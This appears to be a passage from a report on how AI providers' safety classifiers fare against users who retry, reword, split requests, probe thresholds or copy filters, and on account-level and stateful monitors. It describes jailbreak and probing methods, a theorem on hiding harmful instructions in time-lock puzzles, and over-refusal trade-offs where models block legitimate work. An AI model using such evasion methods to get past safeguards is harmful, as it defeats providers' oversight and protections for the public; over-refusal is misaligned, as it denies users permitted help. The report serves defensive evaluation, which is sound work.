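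Judging the same answers again also can't show what the model would have written on another try. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested four models twice on 200 prompts, with one answer per prompt in each run. One retrained model produced unsafe answers 3 percentage points more often than the baseline in one run and 5.5 points less often in the other. The main comparison therefore used eight answers per prompt.

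### Testing filters over many tries

A provider that lets users retry needs to know how its filter performs over many tries. A few tries per prompt are enough to estimate the average unsafe rate, which for Qwen was 7.50% with five tries and 7.54% with 150. But the number of prompts that produced an unsafe output at least once doubled, from 771 to 1,554. That number is a better guide to what a persistent user can get than the average, which measures how often an ordinary request goes wrong.

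A few tries without a miss are weak evidence about any one request. If a request passes five tries without a miss, its true miss rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. After 150 such tries, the limit is about 2%. In Broadwater (2026), *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, models that looked similar with three or fewer answers per prompt had quite different failure rates when more answers were sampled.

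The right number of tries depends on the question. For one of his models, Larsen found that ten answers per prompt, drawn across temperatures, matched the verdict from all 20 more than 97% of the time. Such a sample helps show what a model normally does, but someone trying to get past a filter is looking for a rare failure. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting how the chance of at least one confirmed failure grows with the number of tries. For a user-specific filter, the provider would need to measure the model and filter together and report a separate curve for each threshold, because a user with a looser threshold has a higher *p*.

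Providers can run fewer of these tests by concentrating on the riskiest prompts. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a program on the results of the five-draw run to predict which apparently safe prompts would fail later. The 10% of these prompts it ranked riskiest contained 25% of the later failures for Qwen and 19% for Gemma, compared with the 10% expected from a random choice. Choosing prompts similar to those that had already failed worked nearly as well.

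Providers can also extrapolate from shorter tests. Feng and colleagues used 100 tries per request to predict the share of requests that would fail within 1,000 tries, with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. The usual method, which puts each request's observed rate into the simple formula, was off by 12 points. It treats a request with no failures in 100 tries as if it will never fail, so it underestimates the risk from rare failures. The better method still requires test requests that resemble those of real users.

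### Keeping the flag when the user rewinds

A provider can also limit how many useful tries a user gets. The system has to store each flag outside the part of the conversation that the user can edit, so that the flag remains after the message is gone. It can then count the flagged tries made from the same point and stop offering new drafts from the stronger model after a few. If the chance of a miss on each try is *p* = 1%, the chance of at least one miss is about 3% with a limit of three tries, compared with 63% for 100 tries.

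Even if the system limits the number of retries, it should count repeated flags on an unchanged request roughly as one flag when judging a user's intentions. Suppose 1 in 100 users who ask about a subject has harmful aims, and the filter flags 95% of those users' requests but only 5% of honest users' requests. One flag raises the probability of harmful aims from 1% to about 16%. A second, independent flag would raise it to about 78%. But if the filter always gives the same verdict on the same words, the second flag adds no information, and the probability should stay at about 16%. If the system counted each flag as new evidence, the researchers who resubmitted their harmless puzzle prompts would soon have looked like attackers.

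Edited requests need different treatment, because an edit can be an honest correction or an attempt to disguise the same aim. If the filter scored the deleted message along with the new one, the user could never clear a false positive by editing. A better design would score only the new message and use the stored flag to lower the threshold somewhat. Anthropic doesn't explain in its advice on editing whether the old flag affects the retry, though a deleted message can presumably stay in the traffic the company retains.

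Charging for blocked attempts is another way to discourage endless retries. Anthropic bills users of Opus 5 and 5.5 for some requests that its classifiers block before the model has written anything, which it says is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. It charges for these early blocks only in biology, frontier language model development, and attempts to copy the model's reasoning, which it chose because they had the lowest false positive rates as of September 2026. This limits how often people are unfairly billed for the classifiers' mistakes, but a biologist whose legitimate request keeps being blocked would still pay for each retry.

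A flag tied to one conversation has no effect if the user opens a new one, so a limit on retries also needs a record kept on the account.

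## Rewording a request and splitting it into parts

Users can also change a request instead of retrying it as is. Suppose a school sets its tutoring assistant not to write essays for pupils. A pupil could reword the request by describing the essay differently or claiming to be a teacher who needs a sample. The pupil could also split it by asking for one paragraph at a time.

These methods exploit different weaknesses. Rewording a request works if the classifier fails to recognise the same meaning in different words. Claiming a false purpose works because the system often can't check what users say about themselves. Splitting a request into parts can work even if the classifier makes no mistakes, because no single answer breaks the rule.

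### Why filters miss reworded requests

People can word the same request in a practically unlimited number of ways, but a classifier learns from a finite set of examples. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic broadened that set for an early version of its filters. Language models paraphrased the training examples, translated them and recast them in the style of known attacks, so that the classifier would learn to give all the versions the same label. A rewording unlike any of the training examples can still get a low score.

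Rewording also gives users another chance to get past a filter on requests, whereas resubmitting the same text rarely helps. The filter scores each new wording separately, so its errors are less correlated across attempts, and the chance of at least one miss rises faster with each try than it would with unchanged text.

Checking the answer helps because users can phrase a request however they like but still need certain content in the reply. A recipe has to name its ingredients, however it was requested. Lying about the purpose doesn't change the recipe either, so it doesn't affect a filter that reads only the answer. To get past that filter, the user has to make the model disguise the answer too, which tends to make the answer worse. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, measured this with two kinds of disguise and a set of graduate-level science questions.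 Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly without a disguise, 49% with one kind and 32.3% with the other.

Most filters are also smaller than the models they guard, because a very large filter would add cost and delay to every answer. A small filter may not follow an indirect description or a rare language that the larger model handles easily. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) acknowledges that the classifiers in the company's products were smaller than the ones that outside testers had attacked, and so might be less robust.

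### The theorem of Ball and colleagues

*Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) proves that for some models, no filter with much less computing power than the model can reliably catch harmful requests. The proof relies on the widely believed but unproven cryptographic assumptions that one-way functions and time-lock puzzles exist. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Time-lock puzzles are quick to make but take a set amount of computation to open, even with many processors.

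The best-known time-lock puzzle uses a number *n* that is the product of two large secret primes, *p* and *q*. The solution is the remainder after dividing a very large power of a random number *r* by *n*:

*s* = *r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*

Someone who doesn't know the primes has to square *r* repeatedly, *t* times in sequence. The puzzle's creator can use the primes to shrink the exponent and find *s* quickly.

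Now let *G* be any source of ordinary prompts with plenty of variety. Ball and colleagues prove that there is a model *M*′ and a second source of prompts, *G*′, that makes *M*′ produce harmful output. For any filter *F* that runs significantly faster than *M*′:

P(*F* flags a prompt from *G*′) ≈ P(*F* flags a prompt from *G*)

If the filter flags 1% of ordinary prompts, it also catches only about 1% of the harmful ones. A flag is then no evidence that a prompt is harmful, and the ratio *L*, used earlier for evidence about users, is 1. In the proof, the harmful instruction is inside a time-lock puzzle within ordinary-looking text. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle, but the filter doesn't.

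Their result for output filters is stronger in that it holds even when the filter has more computing power than the model. But it applies only when harm is very hard to recognise from the answer. Their example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering the company away from clients with certain characteristics. If a reader can recognise a dangerous protocol in an answer, a filter can in principle detect it too, and the theorem gives no reason to expect the filter to miss it.

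The theorem also doesn't show that any model in use behaves like *M*′, which Ball and colleagues constructed to look for hidden puzzles and obey what it finds. In an earlier version of the paper, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), Ball, Gluch and colleagues describe such behaviour as contrived, but argue that flaws in cryptography have often seemed artificial until someone exploited them, as in the 2016 theft of over $60 million through a weakness in Ethereum contracts. That is a good reason for a provider not to promise that a filter is unbreakable, but it doesn't show how often ordinary rewording will succeed.

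Their experiments don't settle that either. They ran 1,097 known attack prompts through two filters from 2024, and 34% got past Llama Guard 2 while 79% got past ShieldGemma. Llama Guard 2 has 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and one of the models it guarded had only 3 billion, so its misses in that pairing can't be due to the shortage of computing power that the theorem is about.

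Ball and colleagues conclude that safety needs computing resources comparable to the model's own and access to the model's internals. These requirements matter most for a regulator or customer who has to filter a model that someone else built and may not have made safe. A company that trained the model can inspect it and build a filter that uses its internal activity.

### Tests of classifiers against determined people

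Anthropic has published unusually detailed tests of this kind. In the first, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to try to get past a prototype filter and obtain answers to ten restricted questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with rewards of up to $15,000. After an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, nobody had found a single method that got all ten questions answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. However, the prototype also refused far too many harmless requests. A later version raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computing. In automated tests, it stopped over 95% of attacks, compared with 14% for the model alone.

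Anthropic's classifiers did less well in a public challenge in 2025. Of the 339 people who got past them on the first of eight questions, four got through all eight. Anthropic estimated that this took each of the four at least 33 hours, and 50 hours on average. The classifiers stopped most people, but a skilled person could get past them with about a week of full-time work.

Anthropic can retrain a classifier after someone reports a new attack method. In one experiment, language models wrote variations on attacks from the earlier half of the test data, and staff trained a new classifier on them. The success rate of attacks from the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Rewording therefore helps the defender too, because one reported attack can produce many training examples. However, the false positive rate on a set of hard biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

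An output filter can't interpret some disguised answers without the request. For example, if the user and the model agree on harmless names for restricted chemicals, the answer looks safe unless the filter also processes that agreement. For the next generation of filters, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate input and output filters with an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer together with the conversation that led to it.

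The two-stage design described earlier then reduced the computation the system needed. In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a very small classifier that reads the model's internal activity as the model writes. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate, larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores. In the table, "serious flaw" means a method that got more than five of the eight test questions answered with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

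| System | Attempts by testers | Serious flaws found | Real requests refused | Computing cost relative to the older pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Probe and exchange classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The reduction in compute is much better established than the gain in robustness. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious flaws on average, but would produce one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The questions and rewards also changed between tests. Nobody found a method that worked on all eight questions against the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. Nobody in the reward programme found one against the two-stage version either, but outside experts later did,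 with substantial effort and automated tools.

Government testers have been harder to stop. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes testing by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic gave the testers early versions of the classifiers, the classifiers' scores, models without safeguards, and internal documents. They found several methods that worked across a whole subject, and one led the company to redesign the system instead of patching it. They also found that false statements in a conversation could mislead early classifiers, a flaw Anthropic has fixed. An exchange classifier is more exposed to this than a filter that reads only the answer, because it also reads the user's claims.

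An ordinary attacker wouldn't have the scores or documents, so these tests show that flaws exist but not how easily the public could find them. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows the trend better. The institute's experts compared two models released six months apart and, for some kinds of request, needed 40 times as much effort to break one as the other. They still found weaknesses in every system they tested. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that they later found a method that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI gave them.

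Newer models refuse more disguised requests themselves, before any filter acts. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get prohibited cyber help, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, OpenAI chose the tests, and people may find methods that the tests don't cover.

Better resistance to attack sometimes means more refusals for honest users. Anthropic reports that in cyber tests of its programming tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. Resistance and refusals don't always change together, though. The blogger thezvi notes in *Claude Opus 5* that safety classifiers triggered on 5% of the FrontierBench benchmark, down from 42%, with little change in measured resistance to attack.

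There is less evidence about filters that protect teenagers. OpenAI itself tested Astra's protections for minors. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, ran an independent test in 2025 with accounts registered to minors, but that was before OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens. Its results therefore can't show how well the current filters resist a teenager who rewords a question or gives a false reason for asking.

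### Why splitting defeats a check on single answers

A better classifier can catch a reworded request, but splitting a request can work even when the classifier judges every part correctly. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) pointed out early on that someone who knows how the parts fit together can build a forbidden answer from permitted ones. Each permitted answer may be useful to many honest people, and the harm depends on what the user does with all of them.

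Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, therefore measure how much a user learns from a whole series of answers. Let *p*₀ be the user's confidence in the correct answer to a restricted question before the series, and *p*₁ their confidence afterwards. The leakage is:

*p*₁ × log(*p*₁ / *p*₀)

The logarithms of successive increases in confidence add up across answers. Suppose a user starts at 25%, the chance of guessing right among four options, and three answers raise their confidence to 40%, 60% and 90%. Dividing each new confidence by the previous one and taking the natural logarithm gives 0.47, 0.41 and 0.41, which add up to about 1.28. A filter that allowed any answer adding less than 0.5 would allow all three, although together they raise the user's confidence from 25% to 90%.

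A provider could instead limit total leakage and allow each answer only a small share of it. If users may ask 100 questions, the average answer can use only a hundredth of the limit. The provider could enforce this by withholding answers at random, more often when they could reveal more. But Glukhov, Han and colleagues prove that a guaranteed limit on leakage also makes the model less useful to honest users, because they need many of the same facts as attackers.

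Splitting a request has a disadvantage for the user, because every essential part has to get through the filter, whereas retrying takes only one success. If seven parts each have a 95% chance, and the filter's errors are independent, all seven get through 0.95⁷ ≈ 70% of the time. At 80% each, this falls to 21%. Users can improve these odds by rewording any part that the filter blocks.

### Judging the whole conversation

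The obvious defence is to let the classifier read all the parts together. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested this on agents in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*. They used 582 harmful tasks, each split into three to thirteen requests, and 583 harmless ones. A language model wrote the agent's replies and simulated its tools. They set each classifier's threshold so that it flagged at most 10% of the harmless conversations. A classifier that judged only the agent's latest message caught 78.4% of the harmful tasks, and one that read the whole conversation caught 95.6%.

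The classifier that saw single messages did surprisingly well because many of the parts weren't harmless. In one example, the agent drafts an email to trick people into giving up their passwords long before it sends the stolen data to the attacker. A series of textbook biology questions would contain far fewer such clues, so a classifier that judges one answer at a time would probably do worse on them.

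A flag on a harmful task is only useful if it comes in time, but an early flag may rest on very little evidence. Pramod and colleagues therefore measured how often the first flag came between the agent's first commitment to something harmful and the action that completed the goal. The classifier that read the whole conversation flagged only 16.6% of harmful tasks within that window. The figure rose to 43.3% when it classified the agent's current action, with the same conversation as context, and the best design reached 49.5%. Most of the other flags came too early, often during preparatory steps that did no direct harm.

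An early flag still stops the attack, so it may be the better mistake if only security matters. But it may also interrupt honest users whose work starts out like an attack. The 10% limit on false positives is also far too high for a consumer product. If 1 conversation in 1,000 were harmful, fewer than 1 flag in 100 would be correct. Ordinary traffic would probably trigger fewer false flags than the test did, because the test's harmless conversations were counterparts to the harmful ones. However, the system would catch fewer split requests under a stricter limit.

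The classifiers also flagged versions of the conversations in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. When told to judge the agent's actions, they flagged 28% to 48% of these versions with most of the models tested. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false positives because the agent did nothing wrong. That makes sense if the flag is meant to stop an output. But if the system adds the flag to the user's profile, a refused harmful request may be fair evidence about the user, and the provider should record that the agent refused it.

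Pramod and colleagues acknowledge that these results don't show how well the classifiers would work against people who adapt to them. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) reports a much less encouraging result for one method that adds up suspicion scores over a conversation. The method caught 12.1% of successful attacks but flagged 15.1% of clean conversations. Reading the whole conversation doesn't help much if the scores for individual messages don't help distinguish attacks from harmless use.

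OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra responds more safely than its predecessor when the risk comes from the broader context and no single request is explicitly harmful. OpenAI has also improved how its safeguards handle context from separate conversations. If a provider doesn't link conversations or run checks at the account level, a user could get around a conversation-wide filter by starting a new chat for each part of a request. Even with one of these measures, the provider can't see the parts that came from another company's model or a library.

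### Restricting the grey zone by default

The other defence, which Wybitul's framework relies on, is to withhold dual-use material from everyone who hasn't shown a reason to have it. The filter then doesn't have to work out how the parts of a request fit together. If a project needs six answers about virology and the user can't get any of them, the order and phrasing of the questions matter much less.

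This defence can wrongly block honest users on any question in the restricted area. Anthropic's retrained classifier from 2025 wrongly flagged 21.5% of the hard biology questions. If that rate applied independently to each of seven questions, 82% of honest users who asked all seven would have at least one blocked. An attacker asking the same seven questions would be just as likely to be blocked, so the defence depends on verified access.

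A default restriction also has to cover the pieces of information that people would try to combine. Before launching its 2025 safeguards, Anthropic found that they blocked every question from an internal trial about planning a biological attack. They also blocked 64.6% of a public question set used as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge, and 72.3% of a test of practical virology. Anthropic didn't expect to block all of either set, because both leave out the most dangerous information. But the unblocked questions cover the kind of less dangerous material that someone might try to combine. The company judged it unlikely that anyone could get substantial help through benign-looking questions, because it had designed the classifiers to block such attempts. The public version of its report includes no separate test of that claim.

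Providers can reduce the burden on legitimate users by restricting a narrower kind of work. Like Fable 5.1, Opus 5 lets all users look for vulnerabilities in source code but not in compiled programs, according to the security company NeuralTrust. This restriction doesn't affect most programmers, because they have the source code of their own software, but a defender who has to examine a supplier's program without its source code still needs verified access.

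Some parts of a split request will remain outside any reasonable restriction, because a dangerous laboratory project also needs ordinary skills such as keeping cultures sterile, ordering equipment and calculating concentrations. Blocking those subjects would affect students and technicians everywhere, and an attacker could still learn them from a textbook.

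## Probing the filter to learn where its limits lie

Someone who retries, rewords or splits a request also learns a little about the filter from each reply. Someone who is probing sends requests only to learn about the filter, so a refusal can be as useful as an answer.

### What each reply gives away

If a filter blocks every text that scores above a fixed threshold between 0 and 1, a user who knows the score of every text can find the threshold by repeated halving. If the filter blocks a text that scores 0.5, the threshold is below 0.5. If it shows the text, the threshold is 0.5 or higher. Either result halves the range in which the threshold could lie, and testing a text that scores in the middle of the remaining range halves it again. Ten tests shrink the range to 1/2¹⁰ = 1/1,024, or about 0.001.

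A reply gives less information if the user could have predicted it. If the user expects a block with probability *p*, the average information in the reply, measured in bits, is:

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

A user learns one bit of information from a reply that was equally likely to be an answer or a refusal, but only 0.08 bits on average from a reply they were 99% sure of. Someone who sends only blatantly harmful requests will get a refusal every time and learn almost nothing about the filter's threshold.

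Adding random errors slows the search only modestly. If the filter gives the wrong reply 10% of the time, independently, each reply carries at most 1 − *H*(0.1) ≈ 0.53 bits, so learning ten bits takes at least 19 replies on average instead of 10. This roughly doubles the prober's work, but it also gives every honest user a wrong verdict one time in ten.

Real filters are much harder to map than this one. Users see the text but not its score, so they can't pick a text that scores exactly 0.5. A language classifier also responds to many features of the text at once, so its limit is a surface in a space with many dimensions, and finding one point on it reveals little about the rest. The model's answers vary between tries, so an output filter can give different verdicts on the same request. Retraining also makes earlier replies out of date, as Anthropic's retraining did in August 2026 for many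 everyday biology questions.

### Why one gap is enough

*Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) considers a spammer who wants to get a message past a spam filter with as few changes as possible. It proves that the spammer can find a nearly minimal change without working out where the filter's boundary runs, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the number of features the filter measures. In a longer treatment, *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010), the spammer's search succeeds even though the spammer still knows nothing about how the filter classifies messages in large regions of the feature space.

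The proof requires either the blocked region or the allowed region to be convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. It also assumes that the filter doesn't change during the search. A chatbot's filter may meet neither condition, so the proof can't be used to predict how many queries an attack on one would take. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that the institute's automated probing got past classifiers deployed by Anthropic and OpenAI, using accounts exempt from bans. It recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across many requests.

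### How well a filter can be copied

With a good copy of the filter, an attacker could test requests without the provider seeing them. Gaikwad (2026), in *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries*, measured how many replies such a copy needs by training simple classifiers on seven tasks and then training copies on their replies. On a task about people's incomes, a copy trained on 1,000 yes-or-no replies to random queries disagreed with the original on 2.4% of new cases. Choosing the queries with a published method reduced this to 0.6%. When the classifier also returned the nearest input that would have received the opposite verdict, the copy disagreed on only 0.1%.

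On a toxic-comment task, returning the nearest example with the opposite label cut the queries needed to get a copy within 2% disagreement with the original classifier by a factor of 200, compared with random yes-or-no queries. Chat filters don't return such examples. The closest equivalent is the preview that Chien and colleagues tested, which shows the two worst phrases in an answer. Gaikwad's classifiers were also far simpler than a provider's. Each separated its inputs with one flat boundary, and for the text tasks the copier knew how the original turned text into numbers.

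The survey *SoK* (2026) warns that a copy can match the original closely on ordinary test data and still differ from it on inputs the data doesn't cover. Restricted requests are rare in ordinary text, so an attacker's copy may be least reliable on the requests the attacker cares about most. Auditors face a similar problem when they copy a scoring system to check it for bias. In *Audit Me If You Can* (2026), agreement with the original improved steadily, but the copy reproduced the difference between groups reliably only after roughly 500 to 750 queries.

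### Replies that mark the borderline

Some filters can return a third result besides yes and no. Gaikwad gives the example of a fraud filter that may return "review needed" for 30% of transactions. If it does so only for transactions near its limit, a fraudster who already knows the limit can't get a confirmed approval just inside it. In his simulations, such an attacker never succeeded against this filter, but always succeeded when the filter returned "review needed" at random for 30% of transactions.

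A reply that marks a request as borderline also helps someone who doesn't know the limit, because it shows that the limit is near. If the filter uses a single score, this adds little, since yes-or-no replies already allow a quick search. In the hardest cases with many dimensions, the number of queries needed to copy the filter with error *ε* is proportional to 1/*ε* if the filter withholds verdicts at random, but only to log(1/*ε*) if it marks borderline requests. Reducing the error from 10% to 1% then takes ten times as many queries in the first case and twice as many in the second.

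A chat product can unintentionally reveal that an answer was close to the filter's limit. For example, it might show a preview only for answers with middling scores, or pause visibly while a second model checks a doubtful answer. The provider could disguise the pause by also delaying some clearly acceptable answers, but then more users would have to wait.

### What two accounts reveal together

When thresholds differ between users, a prober can compare accounts. If a member of the public and a vetted laboratory send the same request and only the laboratory gets the answer, the request's score probably lies between their thresholds. With only one account, a prober can't tell whether a blocked subject is off limits to everyone or open to people with the right credential.

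A single comparison between two accounts can mislead, because the model writes a new answer each time. If the filter blocks half the drafts for both accounts, they will get different results half the time even under the same rules. Verified access also makes the comparison harder, since the prober needs control of a vetted account. Someone who publishes answers that the public version withholds may reveal that their account has looser filtering, making it a target for theft.

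Much of what such a comparison would reveal is already public, because Anthropic and OpenAI publish what their access tiers allow. Their judgements about individual accounts, such as Anthropic's trust signals and OpenAI's high-risk flags, are less visible. A malicious user who finds a flag by comparing accounts can abandon the flagged account. An honest user might find a mistaken flag the same way and ask the company to correct it. Auditors also depend on these comparisons to find unfair treatment.

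### What a restriction reveals about the user

A visible restriction can also tell other people something private about the user. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 10% of a chatbot's users are under 18, and that age prediction gives the teenage version to 90% of them and to 5% of adults. Someone who sees the teenage version on a stranger's screen can work out the chance that the stranger is under 18:

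(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 67%

The restriction raises the estimate from 10% to 67%. If the provider mistakenly restricts 1% of adults instead of 5%, the estimate rises to 91%. A more accurate filter makes fewer of these mistakes, but each restriction then reveals more about the user.

Health information is more sensitive than age. If a shopping assistant refuses beer only to customers whose profile records alcohol use disorder, one refusal reveals the diagnosis to anyone who uses the account, such as a relative placing the family's order.

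The provider can weaken this signal by using the same neutral message for several unrelated reasons, such as stock, delivery area and licensing hours. It can give the real reason on a settings page, where an onlooker is less likely to see it. That doesn't help when several people share the account. The neutral message also makes mistakes harder to notice, because a customer who reads that beer is unavailable has no reason to check the profile.

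### Informative and vague notices

Critics of Fable 5's short-lived silent safeguard worried that the secrecy would keep academic researchers from benchmarking the model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. But a provider that tells users about a block still has to decide how much to reveal.

Naming the category that triggered the filter probably helps honest users more than attackers. If a web page about malware in the search results triggers the filter on a programmer's harmless request, seeing the category "cyber" helps the programmer find the cause. Someone who openly asked for malware would already expect that category. But if an attacker disguised the request, the category confirms that the classifier detected its real subject.

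Naming the model that answered lets an honest user judge how far to trust the answer, but it also confirms to an attacker that the filter acted. Explaining how to get verified shows an attacker which credentials to fake, but the programmes already publish their requirements. A sensible notice would therefore give the category, the model and the route to verification, and leave out the score and the words that triggered the filter, because these would show an attacker what to change.

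Theoretical work on people who adapt to a classifier, such as loan applicants who change their finances to get a better credit score, also finds drawbacks to secrecy. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) defines the price of opacity as the extra prediction error from hiding a classifier designed to withstand such behaviour. It gives conditions under which this price is positive, making openness the better policy. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) finds that hiding the classifier can multiply the number of mistakes a decision-maker risks.

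These results depend on people responding to the rules in a predictable way. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) finds that being open about random choices helps with such people, while hiding them helps against an outright adversary. A chatbot has both kinds of user, which favours partial disclosure. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026) similarly suggests that regulators limit how vague a system may be but leave it some freedom within that limit.

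Anthropic has moved towards giving developers more detailed refusal notices. In May 2026, *串流拒絕*, the Chinese edition of its guide to refusals in streamed text, said that refusals came with no explanatory message. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reported that the company promised in June to return a reason with flagged requests about frontier model development. By late November, Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* listed five categories. The table compares it with OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, which covers only one subject.

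| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Reason given for a block | One of five categories with a short explanation, though some refusals have neither | An error code for cybersecurity policy |
| Model that answered | Named in the response, with a marker where a fallback took over | No fallback described for these checks |
| Route to looser filtering | Verification programmes for cybersecurity and life sciences | Trusted Access for Cyber, including Daybreak |
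| What stays undisclosed | The full default fallback routing for each model | How much suspicious activity triggers a limit |

A prober can learn less from OpenAI's error code, partly because it is short. For most organisations, the error also doesn't identify the request that caused it, because it appears only after suspicious activity passes a cumulative threshold. Honest developers can't identify that request either, and have to ask support to review the decision. Organisations whose data OpenAI doesn't retain can also get the error for a single request, from which they can learn more.

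After a fallback, Anthropic's interface can send later requests in the same conversation straight to the weaker model for about an hour, so that developers don't pay for attempts it would predictably block. As a side effect, probers learn less, because those replies presumably carry no new verdict from the stronger model's classifiers.

### Recognising a sequence of probes

A single probe can look like any other request, so the provider has to look for patterns across many requests. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) calls a defence stateful if it keeps a user's past queries and responses and blocks the user once the accumulated evidence points to misuse. Such a defence relies on the user keeping the same account, and attackers may switch accounts.

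The provider has an advantage over the prober because it can see the classifier's scores. An older detection method looks for queries on which the classifier is nearly undecided, a sign that someone is probing close to the decision boundary. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) argues that this warning may come too late, when the attacker has almost succeeded. The paper's method tracks how scores change from one query to the next, because related queries produce a pattern well before they reach the boundary.

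*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) introduces a monitor that works across accounts. It gives each request a suspicion score and groups it with similar requests from other users. When a group contains enough suspicious examples, a language model reads them together. The monitor noticeably delays only about 1% of traffic.

The test spread hacking tasks over many accounts and hid them among 100 times as many harmless conversations. The monitor caught 65.8% of the attacks and wrongly refused something in 1.47% of the harmless conversations. A monitor that read one conversation at a time caught 55% at the same false positive rate. That rate would affect about 400 of 27,200 harmless conversations, which is a serious drawback for a consumer product.

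In a two-month exercise, six testers made over 100,000 attempts against the monitor. They reused variants of the same attack across sessions, even after switching user IDs, and the monitor flagged requests more often as related activity accumulated in other sessions. Within a single conversation, further activity did not increase flagging after the first few thousand tokens (short pieces of text).

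In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) are much more pessimistic about stopping attackers whose accounts the provider can't connect. They split 91 tasks into requests that honest people also make, and allowed each defence to block at most 1% of the matching honest requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. None of the ten defences they tested stopped the attacks within those limits. An attacker who learned from the allow-or-block replies succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for one who kept to a fixed plan.

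The two results are compatible because Brown and colleagues' attackers used similar text, while Sun and colleagues' requests matched honest ones. Someone probing for a gap usually sends many versions of one restricted request, so grouping similar requests should work better against probing than against splitting. Sun and colleagues conclude that when requests look honest, the provider needs something beyond them, such as reliable links between identities or a cost for opening new accounts.

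Honest users can produce the same pattern of requests as people probing the filter. A biologist who edits a wrongly blocked question five times, for example, submits a run of similar texts with scores near the threshold. A detector that reacts to similarity alone would therefore flag many users whom the filter has already wrongly blocked. It also needs to check whether the edited requests become plainly harmless or are still for the same restricted content.

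## Checks that follow the account across attempts

An account-level check is a safeguard that depends on a user's record over many requests. A provider can count how often the filter flags each user and restrict accounts that collect too many flags. This is simpler than finding related requests, which requires comparing their content. The count can reveal attempts to get around the filter because retrying, rewording and probing all tend to take many attempts, and the filter flags a good share of them, while most honest users rarely trigger it.

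### OpenAI's steps from a delay to a ban

To count a person's flags, the provider has to know which requests come from that person. This is easy when people sign in to ChatGPT, but harder when another company builds a product on OpenAI's models, because all its customers' requests come through that company's account. OpenAI asks these companies to include a safety identifier with every request. The identifier is a code that stays the same for each end user, and the company creates it by hashing the user's email address or user ID, which produces a string that doesn't show the original. For people who haven't logged in, OpenAI accepts a session ID instead, so their record presumably restarts with each session.

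OpenAI recommends identifiers but doesn't require them, and it relies on the company to give each person only one. The company has good reason to cooperate because identifiers make it less likely that one customer's misuse will disrupt access for everyone else.

OpenAI currently applies its strictest measures to risky biological or chemical activity. The mildest of these is to hold back the whole answer from a user it finds suspicious while it runs more checks. If the answer fails, the user sees none of it. An honest user whose answer passes only has to wait longer.

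If an organisation's requests repeatedly reach a high risk level, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. When it is highly confident that one end user has broken the rules, it blocks that user's identifier from its models. OpenAI currently has no way to unblock an identifier, even one blocked by mistake. A blocked user may be able to get a new identifier by signing up again, so OpenAI asks companies to stop blocked users from opening new accounts. If the high-risk requests continue, usually for seven days, the whole organisation loses access.

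In cybersecurity, OpenAI suspends access temporarily. If a company supplies identifiers for its end users, OpenAI can suspend one of them after human review and warnings. Otherwise, it may suspend the entire organisation. A company that thinks the suspension is a mistake can ask support to restore access before the seven-day period ends.

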